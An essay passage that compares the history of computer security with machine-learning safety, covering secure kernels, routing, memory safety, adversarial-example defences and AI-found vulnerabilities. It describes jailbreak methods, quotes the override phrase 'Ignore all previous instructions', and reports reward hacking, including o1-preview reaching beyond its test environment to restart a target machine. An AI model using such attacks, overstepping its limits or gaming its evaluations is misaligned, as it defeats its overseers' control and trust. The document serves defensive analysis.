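The labels provided only a narrow kind of security. They stopped secrets from passing to people without clearance, which matters more to an army than to a bank worried about somebody altering its accounts. They could also make a system frustrating to use. Schaefer describes ADEPT-50, an earlier system in which a new file took the highest classification of anything its author had opened in that session, and only people allowed to see all those files could read it. Users regularly created files that they could not open again. In a later Navy experiment with email, a system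 based on the standard model was almost unusable. Adding exceptions made such systems workable but weakened the mathematical guarantee.

Lipner's most damaging point is that evaluated products did no better than others when independent researchers began publishing flaws in the late 1990s. In 2014, the American evaluation scheme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost. Most of the evaluated products, however, were in class C2 or B1, which did not require a full reference monitor. Their failures show that a certificate for modest security features doesn't keep attackers out, but give little evidence about class A1.

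Karger and Schell argue that A1 worked. They cite a kernel for Digital's VAX computers that ran ordinary software at acceptable speed, and another called GEMSOS, which protected traffic on the open internet. Each had helped design one of the two. Manufacturers told them customers would not pay for such security, while customers said nobody had offered it. The examples support the claim that engineers could build such systems, but the systems had too few users to show how they would have held up as mass-market products.

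### Adding security later

While high-security products failed to sell, designs that assumed honest users spread around the world. One was the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) of 1989, which the internet's tens of thousands of separate networks use to announce to their neighbours which addresses they can reach. The neighbours originally had no reliable way to check these announcements, so they generally accepted them and passed them on. In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan and accidentally announced itself to other networks as the route to YouTube. Much of the world lost access to the site for about two hours.

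Engineers published the framework for a remedy in 2012. The owner of a block of addresses signs a record of which network may announce it, and other networks can reject announcements that contradict the record. NIST's monitoring showed that these records covered half of the routes for the older and more common type of address by May 2024, 16 years after the YouTube failure. The records help only where networks check them, and they verify where a route starts but not the path it takes. A 2017 standard covers the path, but hardly any networks have adopted it, because a network gains little from it until its neighbours adopt it too.

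Memory errors, which include buffer overflows, have been even harder to eliminate. Programmers wrote most operating systems and browsers in C and C++, which rely on the programmer to keep data within its allotted memory. Karger and Schell observe that programmers have to work hard to avoid a buffer overflow in C but would have to work hard to cause one in PL/I, the language of Multics. In 2019, Microsoft reported that about 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year were memory errors. In 2020, Google reported a similar share for serious flaws in its Chrome browser. By then, both companies had been testing and patching for many years.

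Writing new code in languages that prevent most of these errors automatically finally made a large difference. Google did this for Android, its phone operating system, without rewriting most of the old code. By its own figures, memory errors fell from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024, and to below 20 per cent in 2025. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the drop in share was not just due to an increase in other flaws. The old code improved too, because engineers kept repairing its flaws and added few new ones. Patching seems to work much better when few new flaws are being added.

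These languages still let programmers switch off the protection where a program must deal directly with the hardware, and flaws can get in there. In 2026, an AI model found such a flaw in a program written in one of these languages to keep cloud customers' virtual machines separate.

### Where security succeeded

Symmetric encryption, in which sender and receiver share a secret key, has one of the best records in computer security. In 1997, NIST invited anyone to submit designs for a new standard, and cryptographers around the world spent about two years trying to break the 15 candidates. The winner became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001. Ten years later, the best published attack on full AES with the shortest key cut the work by a factor of about four, from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹²⁶, still far more than any computer could carry out.

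Attackers therefore tried to break AES before anybody depended on it, and they had a short, exact definition to attack. An operating system has neither advantage. But nobody has proved AES secure, so a new method of attack could still break it.

seL4, the small verified operating-system core, is the nearest thing to what Anderson's panel wanted. In 2009, its developers proved that its C code does exactly what the specification requires, the kind of proof that the Orange Book had given up on in 1983. Testing and ordinary use had exposed 16 bugs in the code, and the proof exposed another 144.

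In a US military research programme, engineers put seL4 into an unmanned helicopter and gave professional attackers control of one part of the helicopter's software during flight. The attackers could not break out of that part or affect the flying. This was a single exercise, but it tested the kernel's purpose, which is to contain a component that has already failed. The proof still assumes that the processor behaves as described, and the Spectre and Meltdown flaws of 2018 showed that many processors leak information in ways their descriptions left out. The proof also does not cover the correctness of programs that run on top of seL4. The main obstacle to verifying larger systems has been the labour, which AI is now reducing.

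Ordinary software improved as well. In January 2002, Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features. The company later adopted the Security Development Lifecycle, which Lipner created. Under this process, developers consider likely attacks while designing a product, avoid error-prone functions and review security before release. By Microsoft's count, Windows Vista had 66 vulnerabilities in its first year, compared with 119 for Windows XP. The database program SQL Server 2005 had three in its first three years, compared with 34 for the 2000 version.

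These are the company's own figures, and they include only the flaws that somebody found. Fewer people used Vista, so it may have attracted less attention. The reduction for SQL Server is so large that at least part of it is probably real.

### The discoveries of 2026

All these counts depend on how good people are at finding flaws, which changed abruptly in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave a limited group of companies and open-source developers access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, so they could start repairing important software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe about a month of tests. They gave the model a program with its source code and asked it to find a vulnerability, and it usually needed no further help.

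The oldest flaw it found had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. An attacker could have used the flaw to crash machines repeatedly over a network. Anthropic ran about a thousand searches of OpenBSD for less than $20,000 in total, which also produced several dozen other findings. The search that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which search would find it.

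Another flaw had existed for 16 years in FFmpeg, which nearly every major video service uses. It began as a mistake in 2003 and became a vulnerability when programmers reorganised the code in 2010. Researchers had tested FFmpeg for years by feeding it millions of random files, and according to Anthropic's announcement of the repair project, automated tools had run the faulty line five million times.

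Neither flaw was the worst kind. Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could have used the FFmpeg flaw to do more than crash the program. They also say that auditors had already removed almost all the simple flaws from such programs, so the years of patching had helped. But the model took full control of ten other fully patched open-source programs. Software that had withstood every earlier search had become easy to break without any change to its code. In a test on Firefox flaws that Mozilla had since repaired, the model produced 181 working attacks, while an Anthropic model from a few months earlier had managed two in several hundred attempts.

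Repair was much slower. Carlini and colleagues reported thousands of serious vulnerabilities, but by 7 April software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities found. To avoid swamping maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, Anthropic was having specialists check each report by hand before sending it. The specialists gave exactly the same severity rating as the model for 89 per cent of 198 reports. The searches had begun only weeks before 7 April, so the low repair figure mostly reflects how long the queue was. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favour defenders in the end, as earlier automated testing tools did, but warn of a turbulent period first.

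On 21 October, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, The Next Web reported. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used AI models from OpenAI and Google. News of the flaws leaked early, and TechTarget reported that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, SC Media UK had reports of successful attacks on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but none of mass exploitation.

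## Does the warning from computer security apply to machine learning?

AI safety researchers often cite this history as a warning. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives the internet as an example, because its designers built it for academics and didn't plan for safety or security. After decades of patches, its protection is still incomplete and increasingly complex. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to large language models. Developers first train these models on enormous amounts of text, then fine-tune them on a smaller set of examples, some of which teach them to refuse harmful requests.

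Between them, the two papers argue roughly as follows:

1. Engineers make most of the decisions that determine a system's safety early in its development.
2. Protection that they add later leaves gaps.
3. An attacker needs only one gap, while the defenders have to close them all.
4. Nobody can rely on a defence until it has withstood years of scrutiny.
5. Developers should therefore design safety into machine learning now, instead of building first and repairing later.

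Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect competition to bring this about. Their example is the 737 MAX, which Boeing developed with unsafe design choices to keep up with its rivals. Two crashes of the plane killed 346 people.

### Six comparisons

Williams-King and colleagues draw six analogies:

| In AI | In computer security | Lesson they draw |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, in which text from a user or a document overrides the developer's instructions | Memory corruption, in which an input overwrites a program's internal data | Keep instructions and data apart |
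| The search for jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's refusals | The search for software flaws nobody knows about | Defenders fall behind if attacks cost much less than defences |
| Safety fine-tuning after the main training | Security added to internet routing | Late protection leaves gaps |
| Reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted | Networks that announce false routes for their own benefit | Verify the solutions separately |
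| A model that behaves well only during tests | Malware that stays inactive on an analyst's computer | Good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use |
| AI whose failure would be catastrophic | Software for spacecraft | Use formal methods |

The comparison with memory corruption is the most useful because it identifies a specific design fault. A language model receives the developer's instructions and the user's text as one string, with no strict boundary between them. According to Williams-King and colleagues, the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" bypassed the developer's instructions on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, until July 2024.

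The spacecraft comparison is weaker because it supports careful engineering more than formal methods. NASA spent about $30 million a year on the space shuttle's 400,000-line program and reduced its errors to 0.01 per 1,000 lines, or about four in total. An average professional program of that size would have 6,000 to 20,000. The shuttle's programmers achieved the lower rate mainly with detailed specifications, inspections and records of past mistakes.

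Williams-King and colleagues predict that attackers will keep winning until developers adopt "more principled defenses". This prediction would be hard to disprove, because people could describe any defence that held up as principled.

### Where the 75 per cent comes from

Hendrycks and colleagues write that about 75 per cent of the most critical decisions for a system's safety are made early in development. They credit the figure to F. R. Frola and C. O. Miller's *System Safety in Aircraft Acquisition*, a 1984 report for the US Defense Department.

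Other writers have used the same report a little differently. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson wrote that Frola and Miller "claim" that 70 to 80 per cent of the most critical safety decisions are made during early concept development. In *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis of space launch vehicles*, Rising and Leveson (2018) later wrote that the two had "found" this, and applied the figure to all safety-related design decisions. From this they concluded by subtraction that only 20 to 30 per cent of safety-critical decisions are still open when engineers draw up the first fault tree.

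None of these works gives any data for the figure or explains how anyone counted the decisions. Counting them would be difficult because "use a camera" might be one decision or 50, depending on how finely the analyst divides it. Somebody would also have to judge which decisions were the most critical.

*Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of System Safety* (Jones, 1987), a US Navy officer's thesis, quotes a Logistics Management Institute study of aircraft acquisition, apparently the same report. According to the quoted passage, a safety programme for a major aircraft cost $5 to 10 million over ten years, so it would pay for itself by preventing the loss of a single $25 million F-18. This is a sensible reason to have a safety programme, but it doesn't show when the important decisions occur. The 75 per cent is best treated as two experienced people's estimate about military aircraft.

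Leveson has a better argument that doesn't depend on a percentage. When a hazard analysis comes after the design is finished, starting again is nearly always impractical. The designers can only defend or patch the design, and reviews turn into disputes about whether the hazard is real. In the braking car, the choice between a camera alone and a camera with radar affects the wiring, the computer and the price. Engineers have to make that choice long before they know how often the trained network will miss people at dusk.

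The manufacturer can retrain the network from scratch every few months, but cannot cheaply fit a radar to 100,000 cars it has already sold. The claim about early decisions therefore seems right for the system around a learned component, but much weaker for the component itself. For language models, the decision that is hard to reverse may be the general design, which mixes instructions and data in one string and has outlasted many models.

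### Does late protection leave gaps?

Williams-King and colleagues argue that a model can act on far more inputs than its safety fine-tuning can cover. They asked a 2024 model which tools were needed to break into a car. It refused in both English and Japanese, but it answered a request in Japanese that asked for a reply in English. They suggest that the safety examples included both languages but no mixture of the two. In another test, a request written in a simple code got past a smaller model's refusal, though the decoded reply was close to nonsense.

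These are single examples, so they show that gaps exist but not how common they are. It's also unclear whether the gaps arose because safety training came late. The braking car's network learned about pedestrians in its main training, and it still has gaps where the training pictures have gaps. Any behaviour that a network learns from examples may not extend to inputs unlike those examples. Williams-King and colleagues do not compare late safety training with early safety training, which they would need to do to support their argument.

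Protection added late has also worked well in parts of computer security. Internet routing is still insecure, so a dishonest network can divert or discard messages. But web browsers now encrypt most of what people send over the internet, and the network cannot read an encrypted message. Williams-King and colleagues accept that a secure layer on top of an insecure system can be a solution.

Such a layer works when it does not depend on the faulty part beneath it. Encryption keeps a message secret even when the routing can't be trusted. Similarly, a radar that can stop the car by itself does not depend on the camera network to find the pedestrian. But a module that checks the car's speed against the camera network's bounding boxes does, so it misses any pedestrian the network misses.

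### Is one flaw enough?

Suppose a network gives a dangerously wrong answer to one input in a million, which might be acceptable in ordinary use. Someone who tries inputs at random has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a bad one in 1,000 tries and a 63 per cent chance in a million, and is almost certain to find one in 10 million. Real attackers do much better because they use the result of each try to choose the next. An average failure rate is therefore weak evidence of how a network will perform against someone who is looking for its failures.

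The claim that attackers need only one flaw is true of a single barrier. With several barriers, an attacker needs a flaw in each, and the same attack has to exploit them all. A coat pattern that hides someone from the braking car's camera does not affect its radar. The professional attackers who controlled one part of the unmanned helicopter's software got no further because seL4 contained them. The defenders did not have to close every gap, only to ensure that no combination of gaps led to harm. This is still difficult because barriers often share weaknesses, but it is much easier than eliminating every flaw.

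### The record of defences

The best evidence for the warning comes from the history of adversarial examples. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined the defences for image classifiers accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They tested the nine whose developers claimed, but did not prove, that the defence would withstand an attacker who knew everything about the network. They broke seven of the nine, six completely and one partly, before the conference took place. The two defences they did not break both relied on adversarial training, in which developers keep generating attacks during training and teach the network to resist them.

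In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues examined 13 newer defences from leading conferences and broke all 13. This suggests that publication at a good conference was weak evidence that a defence worked. It does not show that every published defence fails, because they chose the 13 to illustrate different approaches.

Accuracy under attack has improved since then. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs four standard attacks on each network. In its test on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the attacks can change each brightness value by up to 8 steps out of 255. A network trained with the best-known adversarial training method of 2018 classified about 45 per cent of the altered pictures correctly. A network published in 2024 classified 74 per cent correctly, compared with 94 per cent of unaltered pictures. Its developers estimated that people would classify only about 90 per cent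 of the altered pictures correctly, because some no longer clearly show the original object.

The 74 per cent is an upper limit, since a better attack could lower it. In the 2026 verification competition, a verifier certified 35 per cent for the same size of change, though for a much smaller network. Williams-King and colleagues write that about 9,000 papers have produced no satisfactory long-term defence. This seems fair if a satisfactory defence must keep a model nearly as accurate under attack as without one, but the research has still achieved something.

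*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reports breaking 12 recent defences for language models, most with attack success rates above 90 per cent. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported rates near zero.

Carlini took part in all three of these studies and also co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. Much of the evidence therefore comes from a small group of researchers. This matters less than it would for most research, because anyone can rerun a successful attack to check whether it works.

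### Why developers' own tests misled them

Most of the defences that failed in 2018 had blocked the usual attack without making the network any more robust. That attack relies on gradients, which the attacker uses to calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the output. The attacker then adjusts every pixel in the direction that most increases the network's error.

Suppose a defence rounds each brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the network receives it. Pixels at 100, 101, 102 and 103 all become 96. Tiny changes have no effect, so every gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. The developers measure a very low success rate for the attack and conclude that the network is secure. But a pixel at 105 becomes 112, so raising a pixel from 100 to 105 changes the value the network receives by 16. An attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate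 the gradients as if it were not there, then use them to choose which pixels to push across a rounding threshold.

Nasr and colleagues object that developers often test language-model defences on fixed lists of old attack prompts, or with a general-purpose attack program that has little computing power and isn't adapted to the defence. A defence can get a perfect score on such a list by recognising its prompts. That score doesn't show how well it would handle a real attacker, who will study the defence and try something else.

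Incentives probably contribute too, because developers who break their own defence lose several months' work and a paper they could have published. Leveson sees much the same bias in safety cases.

Nasr and colleagues want defences tested against attackers who know the design and have plenty of computing power. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors could overcome it in 24 hours. That is the right standard for calling a defence secure, but a weaker one can still be worth having. In 1972 Anderson estimated how much each repair added to an attacker's costs, and the cost of a day on a cluster would deter a casual attacker, though not a foreign intelligence service. A developer who reports a success rate should therefore say what the attacker knew, how many tries the attacker had and what they cost.

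### Why learned components resist patching

Hendrycks and colleagues note that short code patches cannot remove all errors from a learned component. The usual repair is retraining, which can change any of the component's outputs.

Suppose the braking car's old network misses 100 of 10,000 test pedestrians and a retrained one misses 80. The new network may detect 50 of the pedestrians the old one missed, but miss 30 that the old one detected. The update would then lower the overall miss rate but put those 30 people in danger. To show that the update causes a new failure in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conflicts, the engineers would need about 30,000 conflicts in which it causes none, and they would need them again after the next update.

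Patches to ordinary software also introduce flaws, as the tiger teams of the 1970s found, so the difference is one of degree. But a programmer can often narrow down what a patch could have damaged. If a patch changes only the dashboard display, and the car's operating system prevents the display software from touching the brakes, nobody has to repeat the braking tests. A network has no such internal barriers. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as lacking both modularity and encapsulation, the properties that let engineers understand a program one piece at a time.

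Engineers can partly avoid the problem by leaving the network unchanged and adding a second detector. If the network misses people on electric scooters, they can train a small detector for scooters and have the software use the boxes from both. The second detector can only add boxes, so everyone the car detected before still has a box. The only new errors in the output are false alarms, which are easy to count. However, if 20 such detectors each stopped the car needlessly once every 1,000 hours, together they would stop it once every 50 hours.

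### Does a defence need years of scrutiny?

Hendrycks and colleagues say that experts' tests are not enough and that solutions must also be "age tested". They give the example of Alfred Kempe, who published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map. Nobody found the mistake in it for 11 years.

To be trusted, a defence needs a determined search for flaws by people or programs that are good at finding them, and how long it has been around probably doesn't matter. The flaw in OpenBSD survived for 27 years, then came to light within about a month of searching with an AI model. The ICLR defences failed within weeks of their acceptance, once capable people attacked them. AES earned much of its reputation in about two years of organised attacks. AI is making such searches faster and cheaper. A formal proof doesn't need one, because a proof checker can find the error directly, and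 would have rejected Kempe's argument on the first day.

Starting early still makes sense because researchers learn from each broken defence. The improvement from 45 to 74 per cent on CIFAR-10 took about six years of proposals and attacks. Rare road conditions also take time to occur, however skilled the testers are.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Most of the braking car's risk comes from dusk, rain, dark clothing and parked vans. Unlike attacks, these don't become more common because the network handles them badly, which is why road testing can put a limit on the failure rate. Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, even though nobody has solved adversarial examples. That would be very hard to explain if a learned component had to withstand every possible attack before it could be safe in use.

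Much of the research also assumes an unlikely attacker, who has a full copy of the network and can change every pixel, but only slightly. An attacker who could alter the images between the braking car's camera and its computer could probably interfere with the brakes directly, and one at the roadside could pull down a stop sign, which would fool human drivers too. Williams-King and colleagues report Carlini's view that researchers may have made the image problem "too difficult to solve" by giving attackers full access to the network, though he adds that language models may be harder still.

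Hendrycks and colleagues criticise the same research for being too easy. Someone who wants to get a stolen film past a copyright filter can rotate the picture or distort it in some new way, and the changes can be visible. Both criticisms seem right, and together they mean that we can learn little from CIFAR-10 scores about the danger to a particular car or filter. The criticisms also make the poor record of defences less alarming for cars than it first appears.

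Developers can also limit access to a model. Hendrycks and colleagues think it may be possible to defend a private model if attackers can only send it inputs and read its outputs. A chatbot company can block an account that sends thousands of nearly identical requests, and an attacker who gets 1,000 tries instead of a million is much less likely to succeed. But attackers can practise on another model first, and Williams-King and colleagues mention attacks that worked across a wide range of models. Access is even harder to limit in a car, because an attacker can buy one and remove the computer.

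The comparison with internet routing has another weakness. Routing is hard to repair because many separate networks have to act, whereas a company that runs a chatbot can replace the model for all its users in a day without needing other organizations to act. However, the new model may have new flaws, and the company cannot recall a model whose parameters people have already downloaded.

Finally, computer security has had some successes, including AES, seL4 and memory-safe languages. These give some reason for optimism about writing the braking car's conventional software and protecting its updates. They give less reason for optimism about the network, because each had an exact definition of what it was supposed to achieve, and nobody can write one for detecting a pedestrian.

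### When the search comes from inside

The reply to the point about the weather is that training, like an attack, is a search, and it can find flaws in whatever measures success. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. They point out that if one network is trained to maximise a score that another network calculates, the first can exploit any error in the second.

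Suppose a scoring network gives top marks to 1 bad output in 1,000. If developers generate ten outputs and keep the one with the highest score, there is about a 1 per cent chance that the ten include such an error. If they generate 10,000, the set almost certainly includes one. Choosing the highest score from a larger set therefore makes developers more likely to select one of the network's rare mistakes, even though the network is no worse than before.

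This could happen in a car without any attacker. Engineers might train a second network to steer, and reward it for smooth journeys in which the camera network reports nobody in the way. Training could favour a position in the lane from which the camera network tends to miss people beside parked vans. The camera network would then miss people more often on the road than in tests on ordinary pictures, because the steering network would keep putting the camera in that position.

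A capable model may also find unintended ways to reach a goal while it is in use. In 2024, OpenAI tested its o1-preview model on a hacking exercise whose target computer had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found the service that managed the test machines, and used it to start the target. Williams-King and colleagues call this a clear case of reward hacking. One could also call it resourceful troubleshooting, but the model still went outside the limits the testers intended, without being asked to.

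Testing is much less informative if a model behaves differently when tested. Williams-King and colleagues compare this with malware, some of which does nothing if it finds signs of an analyst's virtual machine. Hendrycks and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose cars bypassed emissions monitoring. No number of laboratory tests would have revealed what those cars did on the road. The rule of three fails in such cases because it assumes that test conditions resemble use.

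This reply restores much of the warning's force for systems that choose actions to achieve a goal. It matters little for a plain pedestrian detector, which outputs boxes and has no goal during a drive that missing people would help it achieve. Engineers need to know what, if anything, is searching for each component's flaws, because the answer can differ within the same car.

### What engineers should do differently

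| Component | What searches for its flaws | Most useful practice |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian detector on public roads | Normally nothing | Representative tests, with a separate limit for each scenario |
| The car's radio and update system | Attackers anywhere in the world | Conventional security, with small parts that engineers can verify |
| Steering network trained for a reward | Its own training | Tests scored by something that played no part in the training |
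| Language-model assistant that reads email | Anyone who can send an email | Adaptive attacks, and separation of instructions from data |

If nothing is searching for inputs that make the system fail, money spent on resisting tiny pixel changes would usually do more good if spent on pictures of people at dusk. If something is searching, those pictures are still necessary, but the developers also need adaptive evaluation, in which people who did not build the defence receive its full design and a generous budget, and keep changing their attack until it works or the budget runs out. As with the tiger teams, a failed attack does not show that the system is secure.

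Accidental failures and attacks also call for different kinds of disclosure. A manufacturer can publish that its network misses people in dark coats without making such failures more common, but publishing a working attack can cause more attacks. Security researchers therefore usually tell the maker privately and allow time for a repair before they publish. Repairing a learned component may require retraining that only partly works, and the same attack may succeed against competitors' models, so the researchers may have to warn several companies and wait longer.

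Separating instructions from data is harder in a language model than in ordinary software. OpenAI has trained models to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's, but Williams-King and colleagues note that attackers still exploit the confusion between them. Training makes the model more likely to respect the boundary but does not guarantee that it will.

Engineers can enforce a security restriction outside the model. Suppose someone asks an assistant to find the latest invoice in their email and enter the amount in a spreadsheet. One model reads only this request and writes a plan. A second model reads the email but can return only a number, and ordinary software carries out the plan. If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's passwords, the second model cannot add that step.

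The email could still make the second model return the wrong amount. Something similar happened with memory corruption. Once processors could mark an area of memory as data that must never run as code, attackers altered the data that controlled a program's existing code. The separation would also prevent the assistant from handling a request such as "do whatever Anna asks in her email". Users who need that will want the restriction removed, much as ADEPT-50's users were frustrated by files they could no longer open.

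The software that carries out the plan is a small trusted part, like a reference monitor. It can be short enough to verify, and it can block a file transfer or payment that the plan does not include, whatever the models output. It can check that a payment amount is a number below some limit, but not that it matches the invoice.
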